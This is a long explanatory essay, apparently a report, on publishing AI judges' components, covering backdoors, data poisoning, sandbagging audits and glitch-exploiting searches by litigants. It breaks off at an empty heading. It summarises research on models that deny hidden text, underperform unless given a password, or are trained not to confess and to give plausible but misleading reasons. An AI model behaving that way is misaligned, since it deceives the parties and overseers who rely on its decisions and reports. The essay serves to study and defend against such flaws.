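# Should an AI judge's source code be public? Finding backdoors versus exploiting glitches

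## What an AI judge is made of, and the two kinds of flaw

An AI judge is a computer program that decides disputes or entitlements, or drafts decisions for a person to sign. A few are already used in private arbitration, where the parties to a contract agree to have disputes decided by someone other than a court. Whoever runs such a program must decide how much of it to publish. Publishing more helps outsiders check the program, but it can also help litigants who should lose exploit its flaws to win.

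In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh considers both publishing an AI judge's source code, the human-readable instructions of the program, and letting anyone run it. If developers must publish the code rather than keep it as a trade secret, they will find it harder to hide a backdoor, meaning behaviour that someone planted on purpose, and readers may also catch ordinary bugs. If anyone can also run the program, an advocacy group that suspects a bias against poor litigants can test for it without having to persuade the government to run the right checks.

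But litigants can run the program too. They can feed it thousands of versions of the same facts and file whichever version wins. Volokh compares this to the mock juries on which well-off litigants already test their arguments. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because, unlike a mock jury, a public copy of an AI judge costs almost nothing to use and is the same program that will decide the case.

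### Why the danger may be greater than with human judges

Volokh's essay is a thought experiment about a program that writes judicial opinions. Expert readers who don't know who wrote the opinions find them at least as persuasive as those of ordinary human judges. Volokh argues that the legal system should then accept the program as a judge, provided that someone can protect it against hacking and similar attacks. He spends several pages on whether anyone can do so.

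Volokh notes that human judges are open to much the same attacks. Criminals bribe them and threaten their families. He cites an account of Chicago in the 1970s and 1980s in which half the judges in the country's largest circuit court were for sale or otherwise compliant. Honest judges can be manipulated too. A shrewd litigant hires a lawyer the judge likes, or dwells on a legally irrelevant injury that makes the judge sympathetic. An AI judge has no family to threaten and no salary to worry about. Replacing a human judge with a program therefore exchanges one set of weaknesses for another, and the choice between them depends on which set is worse.

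Volokh gives two reasons for thinking that an AI judge's flaws might be more dangerous than a human judge's. The first is scale, because a single program may decide far more cases than any human judge, perhaps every case in a jurisdiction. Whoever corrupts it or finds its weak spot can therefore benefit many times over. Even if a court system used a mix of programs, one of them might still decide a large share of the cases. Volokh grants that human failings can also be widespread, since judges often share a background, a culture and a method of selection, but he still thinks mass exploitation is a greater danger with AI.

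The second reason is that an AI judge's mistakes are less familiar. Lawyers know roughly what kinds of mistakes human judges make, and they expect irrelevant influences to have modest effects. A few "magic words" might make an AI judge rule for one side, which nobody expects of a human judge. Volokh says only that no one knew how likely this was, which was a fair report of the evidence in 2019.

He tentatively concludes that these problems are serious but should not rule out AI judging altogether, especially if it makes justice much faster, cheaper and less prone to human bias. He extends the warning to programs that only draft for a human judge, because the judge may spot some of the problems but not all.

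Volokh also hopes that the armed forces, which will come to depend on AI systems with the same weaknesses, will pay for general solutions that courts can borrow. This offers more reassurance about intruders than about litigants. A court has to read whatever the parties file and normally has to give the loser reasons, whereas an army can keep its software secret and has no duty to explain its decisions to the enemy.

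### The parts that an institution can publish

Volokh distinguishes publishing the code from letting people run the program. An AI judge built on a language model (a program trained on a large body of text to continue and answer text) has more parts than this distinction covers, and an institution can release some of them without the others.

- Source code. In a system of this kind the code may do little more than sort documents, pass them to the model and store the answers. A reader could understand every line of it and still have no idea who will win.
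- Instructions, usually called prompts. These are passages of ordinary language that tell the model what to do with a case file: list the claims, match each claim to its evidence, draft an award.
- Training data, the texts from which the model learned. For an AI judge these may include past decisions.
- The training procedure, meaning the recipe: which data the developers used, in what order, and how they corrected the model's answers.
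- Weights, the learned numbers that determine how the trained model responds. They fill a very large file, and people cannot read them as they read code. Volokh foresaw this difficulty when he wrote that successful designs would probably rest on machine learning, whose decision structures humans cannot easily follow.
- Test access, the ability to submit trial cases and see the answers without seeing how the program arrives at them.

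Publishing the weights also gives everyone test access that the institution can't control. When an institution offers trial runs through its own website, it can cap the number of trials, ask users for their names, and notice when somebody submits the same case hundreds of times with slightly different wording. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable computers can run the model in private, as often as they can afford, without the institution knowing. The institution can't take the file back, so it can only replace the model with another one.

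Someone with the weights can reproduce the AI judge exactly only if they also have the prompts, the surrounding code and any reference documents the system consults. With the weights alone, they have a system that closely resembles the judge. Experiments on it are informative but may mislead.

The reverse case, publishing code without weights, matters more for anyone who thinks of publication as a matter of source code. A language-model judge cannot run without its weights, so an institution that publishes only the code gives litigants no way to test the judge and gives inspectors little to inspect.

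### Backdoors and glitches

Suppose a roofing subcontractor claims $60,000 for extra work. The contract allows payment for extra work only under a written change order. Nobody signed one and no exception applies, so the claim should fail.

Now suppose a programmer who helped to build the AI judge has trained it to find the change-order requirement waived whenever a claimant's statement contains the phrase "as more particularly appears below". The programmer sells the phrase to the subcontractor, and the claim succeeds. A backdoor is hidden behaviour like this, which someone planted on purpose and which a secret cue, called the trigger, sets off. Volokh imagines a backdoor in a supreme court, where AI justices vote properly in all but the few cases that contain the trigger.

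Suppose instead that nobody planted anything. In the past awards the model learned from, claimants with good lawyers won more often, and good lawyers tended to set out their dates in a table. The model learned to treat a table of dates as a sign of a sound claim. The subcontractor adds one and wins. This is a glitch, an unintended error that makes a legally irrelevant feature of a submission change the decision. Volokh gives a similar example, in which a model relies on particular words because they happened to go with success in earlier cases. He calls shaping a submission to benefit from such an error "glitch exploiting" rather than "gaming", the usual word, which he finds ambiguous.

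The subcontractor receives the same undeserved $60,000 either way, but the two flaws differ in who knows about them at the start. The programmer knows the backdoor's trigger from the first day, so keeping the system secret doesn't stop the programmer and makes it much harder for anyone else to discover the backdoor. Nobody knows about the glitch until someone finds it by accident or by searching, and publication makes searching easier for both honest testers and dishonest litigants.

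The distinction between backdoors and glitches can become less clear over time. An engineer who discovers a glitch and keeps it secret has something that works much like a backdoor, although nobody built it. A stranger who finds a real backdoor in published material can use it until someone removes it.

### Who might misuse the system

Volokh names three kinds of hacker. An intruder breaks in from outside and changes the program. A rogue designer plants a backdoor and sells access to it. The program's vendor may order its designers to plant a backdoor, perhaps because the company is often a litigant itself. We can add the data poisoner, who plants a backdoor or a bias by tampering with the training data and need never touch the program. The litigant changes nothing in the system and only searches for a submission that works.

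The table shows how publishing each part would affect each of them. The entries on code and trial runs mostly follow Volokh's reasoning, and the others extend it to parts he did not discuss. "Helps" means that publishing the part helps anyone who wants to misuse the system.

| Part made public | Intruder | Rogue designer | Vendor | Data poisoner | Litigant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Helps the search for a way in; hinders later tampering, because auditors have a clean copy to compare | Hinders: strangers can read a planted rule | Hinders, if the public copy is the one in use | Little effect | Helps a little: shows fixed rules and cut-offs |
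| Prompts | Hinders: an altered instruction no longer matches the public text | Hinders: a slanted instruction stands in plain words | Hinders, on the same condition | Little effect | Helps: shows what the model has orders to look for |
| Training data | Little effect | Hinders: planted examples lie open to search | Hinders a skewed choice of data | Hinders, but also shows what a planted text should resemble | Helps: shows which features went with winning |
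| Training procedure | Little effect | Hinders, if others can repeat the training and compare | Hinders, on the same condition | Helps: shows which sources feed the model and who screens them | Little effect |
| Weights | Hinders: a swapped file no longer matches the public one | Hinders weakly: testers can hunt for the trigger without limit | Hinders weakly, if the public file is the one in use | Hinders weakly | Helps most: unlimited trials in private |
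| Test access | Little effect | Hinders weakly: a tester must hit on the trigger | Hinders a broad bias more than a narrow trigger | Hinders a broad bias more than a narrow trigger | Helps, within the limits that the operator sets |

Publishing the source code does little against a dishonest vendor unless somebody can confirm that the published program is the one in use. The vendor controls the release, so it can publish a clean program while running a different one. This problem mostly doesn't arise with a rogue designer, whose employer would want to catch them.

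The table leaves out harm to third parties. Past awards may contain the business secrets of people who never agreed to appear in training data, which is a reason not to publish the awards even if litigants could not exploit them.

### A system in use: the AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a large not-for-profit arbitration provider in the United States, runs a system called the AI Arbitrator. When it opened in November 2025, it took only construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). As of December 2026, the association also offers it for commercial cases, still with two parties and documents only (American Arbitration Association, *AI Arbitrator* page). Both sides must opt in; otherwise, the case goes through the association's traditional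 process.

To start a case, the claimant files and pays $2,500. The parties then take turns submitting their arguments, exhibits and legal authorities, with ten business days for each turn. The software summarises each side's submissions, and the parties correct or confirm the summaries. It also summarises the whole case, with a timeline, and the parties may comment on this summary. A human arbitrator, whom the software selects from the American Arbitration Association's roster, reviews and edits a list of the key issues. The software analyses those issues and drafts an award. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

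In its public answers to common questions, the association plays down the software's role, saying that a human always decides the case and that the AI acts mainly as a tool for analysis and summary. But under its rules, both parties consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision" when they choose the process. In the American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, Diana Didia, the association's chief information and innovation officer, contrasts the system with tools that merely assist an arbitrator, since it proposes outcomes that the arbitrator must validate. Because the program drafts the decision that a person signs, it counts as an AI judge.

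The system also shows how many parties can contribute to a modern AI judge. Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, explains in its *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* that the name is shorthand for a series of agents, separate AI programs that each handle a stage of the case. According to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*, the association developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and on examples that experts had labelled. Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, an extract from an article in The Verge, reports that the system is built on OpenAI's models. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that it also uses libraries of legal prompts, and Didia describes how it looks up material in a fixed collection of documents before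 it answers.

So at least three organisations could introduce a flaw, and none of them necessarily holds all the parts. OpenAI offers most of its models only as a service, without releasing the weights. If the AI Arbitrator runs on one of those, the association could not publish the weights. Didia also points out that developers keep upgrading the underlying models and that operators must then revalidate their systems. Anything the association published would therefore describe the system only as it stood on one date.

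The parties can see the summaries of their own submissions and of the case, as well as the final award. They may also pay for copies of case documents on the platform, unless the association considers them privileged or confidential. They do not see the software's analysis of the key issues or the draft award. The rules give them no right to inspect the code, prompts, weights or training awards, and the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or any employee of the association as a witness in later proceedings. The rules also don't provide for trial runs, though a separate product, the Resolution Simulator, gives a single party a simulated, non-binding decision.

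The association says its platform is not a black box, which is true of the first half of the process. A party who reads the summaries can catch a claim that the software has summarised wrongly. But the glitch in the roofing example would affect the analysis and the draft, after the software had summarised everything correctly. A party who sees only the final award cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. Hiding the draft does, however, prevent litigants from learning from it which phrases influenced the software.

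Omer Er, a partner at the law firm Michelman & Robinson, argues in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report) that parties cannot give informed consent unless the institution tells them how much the AI was involved and what dataset it used. Er adds that a dataset of past awards carries the biases of the people who wrote them.

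For now, then, most of the protection comes from the human arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association also tests the software. Its slides for a United Nations trade law body, *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), describe evaluation against completed cases before launch and continuing review of the arbitrators' edits, with human parity as the benchmark. These tests measure ordinary performance, which a backdoor is designed to leave unchanged.

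It is harder to establish how closely the arbitrators read. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* criticized the association in March 2026 for publishing no firm guidance on how deeply they must review the submissions and the draft. The rules normally allow five business days between the deadline for the parties' comments and the award. Once the award is out, the arbitrator may correct clerical, typographical and calculation errors but may not reopen the merits, even if the first review missed a flaw.

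Other designs omit even the first. *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) presents Arbitrus.ai, a commercial service that automates the whole arbitration. Two of the three run the company that sells it. The paper reports that in 100 hypothetical disputes the service invented nothing and cited only two sources without proper grounding. These are good results on ordinary cases, but they don't show how the service would respond to a litigant who had found the right phrase to exploit it. No arbitrator would read the award before it was issued.

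## What inspectors can find in the code and in the trained model

Tests on ordinary cases, like those behind the AI Arbitrator and Arbitrus.ai, would miss a backdoor. Whether an honest inspector can find one by looking more closely depends on what they may examine and who planted it. If someone only tampered with the training data, inspectors can work out the backdoor afterwards under certain conditions. A skilled designer who controls the training can make a backdoor harder to find, and for some kinds of model can hide it from everyone.

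### Test access

An inspector with test access can find any flaw that often affects the judge's output. To test for bias against claimants without lawyers, the inspector submits pairs of cases that differ only in whether the claimant has a lawyer, then counts the results. Small biases take more cases to detect. By the usual statistical standards, an inspector needs about 1,600 cases in each group for a good chance of telling a 50% success rate from a 55% one, although matched pairs reduce that number. A script can run these trials overnight if the operator allows that many.

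A narrow trigger is much harder to find. The judge in the roofing example misbehaves only when a statement contains one particular phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase would find it only by chance.

*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) shows how much depends on knowing the cue. Russinovich trained language models from six families, with 4 billion to 120 billion weights, to ignore any text between two markers. The backdoored models summarised documents as if the marked passage were missing and denied that it was there. A party who had to disclose a damaging email could put the markers around it, and an AI judge with this backdoor would decide the case as though nobody had written the email.

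An inspector who knows the markers can expose the backdoor in minutes. Russinovich placed eight facts between the markers and asked the models about each one. The original models recovered all eight, and the backdoored models recovered none. Without knowing the markers, an inspector sees almost nothing wrong, because the backdoored models behaved nearly as before on unmarked documents. Five of the six lost no more than 1.6 percentage points on any of three standard benchmarks.

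A smaller experiment comes closer to a judge's work, since the model had to read a file and report what was wrong with it. Each of 18 computer programs contained a security hole inside the marked text. The original 80-billion-weight model flagged all 18 holes, and the backdoored version flagged eight. A model that Russinovich had blocked from reading the marked text also flagged eight, by noticing a gap or guessing from the surrounding code, so the backdoored version did no better than a model that couldn't see the holes.

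### A backdoor that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that cleverer testing would not solve the problem, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a loan program. The bank can check the program's accuracy on applications it kept back. But the firm wants a side business selling applicants instructions for changing a few digits of their application so that the program always approves it. The firm therefore needs a program that passes every check the bank might run and still approves the altered applications.

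Goldwasser and colleagues define the problem for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". A backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input very slightly so that it gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method can distinguish the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one. Undetectability has a weaker form, where the inspector can only submit inputs, and a stronger form, where the inspector has a complete description of the classifier.

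Their first construction, which works with any model, achieves the weaker form with a digital signature. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The backdoored program treats one part of each submission as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the program gives the answer the planter wants. Otherwise, it passes the submission to the normal model.

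A tester could catch the program misbehaving only by submitting a valid signature, which would mean forging one, so even a billion trials would produce only normal answers. The proof assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). Nobody has proved that they exist, but digital signatures would be insecure without them, so an institution can't reasonably count on the assumption being false.

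Someone who collects submissions that used the backdoor still can't create a new one that works, because each signature fits only its own message. But any opponent who spots the roofing phrase in a winning statement can copy it into the next one.

Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the checking step from people who can read the program. If the step is in ordinary code, a reviewer will find a signature check in a program for deciding construction disputes, and the vendor will have to explain why it is there. This may be the strongest case for publishing source code, because publication is also unusually safe here. Readers learn that the backdoor exists but can't use it without the secret key.

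A careful attacker would not put the signature check in ordinary code, though. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a neural network with only four layers of simple calculations can carry out certain signature checks, so an attacker could hide the check among the weights of a larger network. They don't prove that it would escape someone who examined the weights, but reading the source code would not reveal it.

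### Source code

Inspectors can find whatever is in the code fairly well by reading it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) explains why by comparing published software with published language models. Programmers write code for other people to read and change, and what a line of code tells the computer to do is closely tied to what the program does. Anyone can also rebuild a suitably prepared program from its published code and check whether the result matches the program in use bit for bit.

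Inspectors therefore have a serious chance of finding a planted rule in an AI judge's code or a slanted sentence in its prompts, as well as some honest mistakes. For example, the code might cut off each party's documents after a fixed number of pages, so that the last exhibits never reach the model. A reader of the code would see the cut-off, while a tester might see only that long cases produce strange results. Zingg and colleagues add that some models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing them, have come with malicious loading scripts. They also say that readers of the training code can catch a developer who manipulates the choice or order of training examples.

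Publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will find its flaws. Bugs in public code can survive for years, and Zingg and colleagues cite a comparison that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of known vulnerabilities. Someone has to read the code, and a program for deciding subcontractors' claims will attract fewer volunteers than a web browser. The larger difficulty is that the code of a language-model judge mostly passes documents to and from the model, whose weights determine the decision.

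### Weights

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without limit, compare the file with an official fingerprint, and measure the activity inside the model as it processes text. But Zingg and colleagues stress that particular weights can't be clearly linked to particular behaviour, and they judge that publishing weights and data does not currently help in any meaningful way to detect poisoned models.

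The second construction in Goldwasser and colleagues, which applies to a simple type of network with one hidden layer, shows how bad the situation can get. The training procedure first picks many random directions, measures each input along every direction, and passes each measurement through a cosine. It then learns how much weight to give each result, and the sign of the weighted total decides the case.

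A dishonest trainer follows this procedure on the client's own data and cheats only when picking the random directions. The directions look random but share a pattern tied to a secret key. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the total, so the side that would have lost wins.

Someone who has the weights and the training data still can't tell this network from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers also relies on these problems being hard. A client could demand proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data, but would still be fooled unless that proof also covered the random numbers used in training.

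This result is alarming, but it concerns a model that nobody would use to decide a lawsuit. The model's first layer is never trained and keeps its random initial values. A modern language model has many layers, and its developers train all of them. The backdoor is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a further weakness of this construction. People without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well as the planter's do, so the backdoor adds little to the network's existing vulnerability.

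Later work by Bogdanov and colleagues removes some of these limits by extending the result to networks with many layers. The first layer must consist of fixed random numbers that compress the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a range. Under these conditions, the holder of the key can change an input drastically while barely changing the output.

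The strength of such a backdoor is the ratio of the smallest change in output that an outsider can achieve with two different inputs to the largest change that the key holder ever has to accept. A ratio above 1 gives the planter an advantage. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the strength grows roughly as 2 to the power *n*/*m*, while the statistical difference between an honest and a backdoored network shrinks roughly as the square root of *m*/*n*. With a hundredfold compression, and ignoring smaller factors, the difference is about 0.1. An inspector with unlimited computing power would then be right about 55% of the time when judging whether a single network is honest.

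*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to plant backdoors in ordinary image classifiers. The claim that these backdoors are undetectable again depends on the assumption that certain computational problems are hard to solve. Three existing detection tools did little better than guessing on the paper's models.

The results are weaker for language models, which are the case that matters for an AI judge. Bogdanov and colleagues describe one extension to language models as far from practical, partly because it requires even honest models to contain scrambled circuits that no normal developer would include. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another extension, by Draguns and colleagues, in which inspectors who have the weights cannot trigger the backdoor, although it is not fully hidden from them. So no one has yet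 shown a practical, provably undetectable backdoor in the kind of model that drafts awards. This should give only limited comfort to an institution that distrusts its vendor, because the vendor only has to get a backdoor past the inspectors it actually faces.

### How inspectors have fared with language models

Russinovich's experiments with the hidden markers also tested whether a probe, a small statistical program that reads a model's internal activity, could recover the ignored text. In the simpler backdoored models, the probe recovered it with 57% to 79% accuracy, compared with 2.5% by chance, even when the model's output included a denial that the text existed.

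Russinovich then trained stronger versions that the probe could detect no better than chance. These could still be detected through attention, the mechanism language models use to draw on earlier parts of a text, because attention to the marked passage fell far below its normal level. Three attempts to evade both checks failed to produce a working backdoor, though Russinovich doesn't claim that it's impossible.

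Inspectors can use either check only to test an existing suspicion. When Russinovich supplied a list of 192 possible marker pairs, the attention check ranked the true pair first in every backdoored model examined. A search program that had to find the markers without a list never succeeded. The weights are therefore far more useful to an institution once somebody has a lead, such as a tip from a former employee or a phrase that keeps turning up in surprising wins.

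Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested inspectors against people who were trying to fool them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, led the study. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not deliberately underperform but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to find the two underperforming models.

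In 160 person-hours, with access to the models' outputs and internal activity, the inspectors classified one of the five models correctly. They accused all three innocent models and missed one of the guilty ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly. Random guessing would average 2.5. The inspectors did poorly partly because they relied heavily on outputs, which the other team had made misleading. A probe for deception correctly flagged a guilty model, but it also raised false alarms, and the inspectors didn't know how far to trust it.

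Further training was the most useful technique. A single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in the guilty models. But training sometimes improved innocent models too, so an improvement didn't prove guilt. Five models and one team of inspectors are too few to establish a reliable success rate. The guilty models misbehaved whenever the password was absent. A backdoored judge could be harder to catch, because it would behave well until it received a submission that triggered the backdoor.

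Other inspectors have done better. In a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams uncovered a model's hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) builds on Marks and colleagues' techniques.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a larger scale. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model with one of 13 sets of tools. It submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

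Ordinary conversation alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings and had the target continue them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did worse. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one easy group of models, made little difference on another, and in one case made results worse.

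*AuditBench* shows that giving inspectors the weights achieves little unless they have tools that turn the weights into evidence. It does not show that test access is better than access to the weights, because an investigator with the weights can use every outside tool as well. The best outside tools in the benchmark also control how the model receives its text, which a court's website with a box for trial submissions would not allow. The hidden behaviours were also mostly broader than a backdoor. Flattery, for example, appears in everyday answers, so talking to the model is a sensible way to find it.

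Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, work on building such tools. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes the team's shift to a more pragmatic approach, which it judges by tasks that researchers can test on today's models. For now, even specialists can only partly read the weights an institution publishes.

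An institution that builds its AI judge on a closed model, as the American Arbitration Association may have done, can test the model that does the reasoning but cannot inspect its weights.

### Training data

Training data look more promising, because people can read them, but a small amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data containing a fixed number of poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain trigger.

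A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a finished model on more specialised examples.

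The figure of 250 may not carry over to a subtle bias in a leading model, because producing gibberish is a crude trick and a model with 13 billion weights is small by 2026 standards. The result is still bad news for inspectors, because larger collections of text don't dilute the poison as people had assumed, and they make it harder to find.

*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the case of an AI judge, since it examines language models that grade other models' answers. The researchers trained a grader on 100,000 examples to give marks from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of the examples so that it would favour answers containing a rare word. They then compared three attackers. The weakest could only add texts to the training data, like someone who posts on a website and hopes that a developer collects the page. The next could also choose the marks, like a dishonest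 annotator. The strongest controlled the inputs and the marks, and chose which examples to poison.

| What the attacker controlled | Average mark before poisoning | Average mark after | Share of answers with top marks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Texts and marks | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| Texts, marks and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

An attacker with full control who poisoned only 1% of the examples got top marks for 81% of their answers. A grader that compared two answers, a task closer to deciding between two parties, chose the attacker's answer 95% of the time, up from 22.5%.

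Ordinary testing would not have exposed the poisoned graders in the table, because on clean answers each agreed with a reference model at least as often after the poisoning as before. But the clean grader agreed with the reference model only 42.5% of the time, so matching it is a low standard, and some poisoned graders with subtler triggers did noticeably worse. The weakest attacker achieved little, and nothing with the subtler triggers, so for a court, annotators and staff who handle the training data are a bigger worry than strangers on the internet.

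Zingg and colleagues argue that the underlying language model's training data are too vast to inspect in enough depth, even with automated tools, and that attackers can disguise the poisoned data they add. An inspector who did find poisoned data might be unable to tell who put it there, since the developer could have collected it innocently. Some of the data may also come from other language models, whose training is secret and whose traits the new model can inherit.

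An AI judge's specialised training data are easier to check than the data behind its underlying model. A few lawyers could read the AI Arbitrator's 1,500 or so construction awards over some months and compare each with the original on file. This would not rule out a backdoor in the underlying model, but it would cover the part of the training in which an insider can most easily teach the system to favour whichever side uses a particular phrase.

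Even an inspector who reads the training data perfectly still has to confirm that those data produced the weights. Software inspectors make the equivalent check by rebuilding the program. Zingg and colleagues explain that nobody can do the same with a leading language model. Training costs too much for almost anyone to repeat, and two runs with the same data and code don't yield the same weights. Some methods can prove how a developer trained a model, but so far they work only for small models or limited stages of training. A dishonest vendor can therefore publish clean data alongside weights that it trained on other data.

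Inspectors have one advantage over an attacker who works only through the data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only by how they label examples. To plant a backdoor, such an attacker must supply enough examples for the model to learn which inputs count as triggers. An inspector with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the inspector to learn, it was also too hard for the model, and the backdoor doesn't work. Experiments on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights were consistent with this account.

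This prevents a data poisoner from planting a signature-style backdoor, but not a rogue designer or vendor, who can set the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. It also doesn't help the inspector discover that a backdoor exists. The inspector needs examples of submissions that trigger it, and will usually get them only after something has gone wrong. Institutions therefore have good reason to keep every submission in its original form, including the spacing and file data, along with the exact version of the judge that read it.

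### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since detection is so unreliable, an institution may prefer treatments that work whether or not a model has a backdoor. Tong and colleagues had their best result with model merging, which averages the weights of two models trained from the same starting point. They merged a grader that gave marks with one that compared answers. The attacker's rate of top marks fell from 93.8% to 0%, the average mark fell from 4.90 to 1.62, and agreement with the reference model rose. Further training on clean data instead of merging reduced the rate of top marks to 6.25%.

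Merging takes little compute and doesn't require a clean model, since both models in the experiment were poisoned. But the experiment tested only the rare-word trigger, and the attackers had not prepared for the defence. A vendor who knew the court would merge its models could try to plant a backdoor that survives merging.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a reason to expect such preparation to work, at least against further training. They prove that a planter can rebuild any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that the standard training method leaves unchanged.

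Another defence adds random noise to each input and averages the answers over many noisy copies. It works if the noise is larger than the change that sets off the backdoor. Someone who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and adding enough noise to stop that backdoor may ruin the classifier for honest users. These defences are worth applying, but an institution that uses them still won't know whether the model had a backdoor.

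### Why written reasons do not reveal a backdoor

Lawyers may feel that this overlooks their oldest safeguard, the requirement that judges give reasons. They may expect a bad decision to come with bad reasons, so if the subcontractor wins because of a planted phrase, the award should look odd.

The model need not mention the phrase in its award, because once the phrase has swayed the result, the model writes the reasons that usually accompany that result. In the roofing case, the award would probably explain that the contractor watched the extra work go ahead without objecting, and so waived the requirement for a written change order. Contractors do sometimes waive such requirements, and the model was trained on many awards that argue the point well.

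*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes a related argument about software that explains automated decisions after the fact. When an applicant wants to challenge a bank's refusal of a loan, the two sides have opposite interests, and the bank supplies the explanation. A complex model usually allows many different explanations of the same decision, so the bank can pick one that suits it without saying anything demonstrably false. A carefully chosen explanation will pass an examiner's check that it fits the decision.

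Their argument concerns tables of personal data, such as income and age, not written judgments, but it applies quite well to a dishonest vendor, who can train the judge to write respectable reasons. If a rogue designer has corrupted an honest institution's judge, the institution will pass on misleading reasons in good faith.

Russinovich had another language model examine 1,124 answers from each of the strongest backdoored models for signs that they had used the ignored text. It found no more signs than in answers from models that could not read the text at all. In one example, a document gave a patient's type of cancer inside the markers. When asked about it, the backdoored model replied that the document mentioned a tumour but didn't specify the type. The answer sounds careful, and only someone who had read the document would know it was wrong.

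As a defence, Tong and colleagues showed the poisoned grader five examples of marking with a written rationale, hoping it would reason the same way and mark fairly. Under the strongest attack, it still gave the attacker top marks 75% of the time.

A model's stated reasons help inspectors when they mention the bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical questions and asked an AI auditor to identify them from outside. The auditor's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning. An institution should therefore keep any reasoning its AI judge writes out, because an accidental bias may well appear there. However, someone who plants a backdoor can also train the model not to mention it, much as Sheshadri and colleagues trained theirs not to confess.

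## What litigants can exploit, with and without access

A litigant who can try many versions of a submission and see how the AI judge responds to each can look for glitches without an accomplice at the vendor.

### How a search works

The roofing subcontractor's $60,000 claim should fail because nobody signed a change order. Suppose the court offers test access and the subcontractor has a script that rewrites the statement of claim a thousand times. Every version states the same facts and relies on the same documents, differing only in things the law ignores, such as paragraph order, headings, or the choice between "agreed" and "confirmed". The script submits them all, and the subcontractor files the one that did best.

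The search goes faster if the judge reveals more than the winner's name. With a score, an amount of damages or an analysis of each issue, the subcontractor can see which losing versions came close and concentrate on those.

Much of what a litigant learns from trial runs is harmless, and some of it helps the court. The subcontractor may learn that its claim fails for lack of a document, and then find an email in which the contractor agreed to pay. It may also learn that its best argument is buried on page 30. Lawyers use mock juries for the same purposes. But Volokh thinks testing thousands of versions may be bad for the justice system, especially if the winning strategy exploits a glitch and the result is legally unjustifiable.

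A rough test for telling honest preparation from glitch exploiting is whether the party could openly tell the judge why it made the change. A party can offer "We added this email because it shows that the contractor agreed" as an argument, but not "We put the dates in a table because your software favours tables". But a table of dates also helps a human reader, and the filed document doesn't show whether the author chose it for clarity or after a thousand test runs. An institution therefore can't reliably catch glitch exploiting by reading what the parties file.

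### What a search gains

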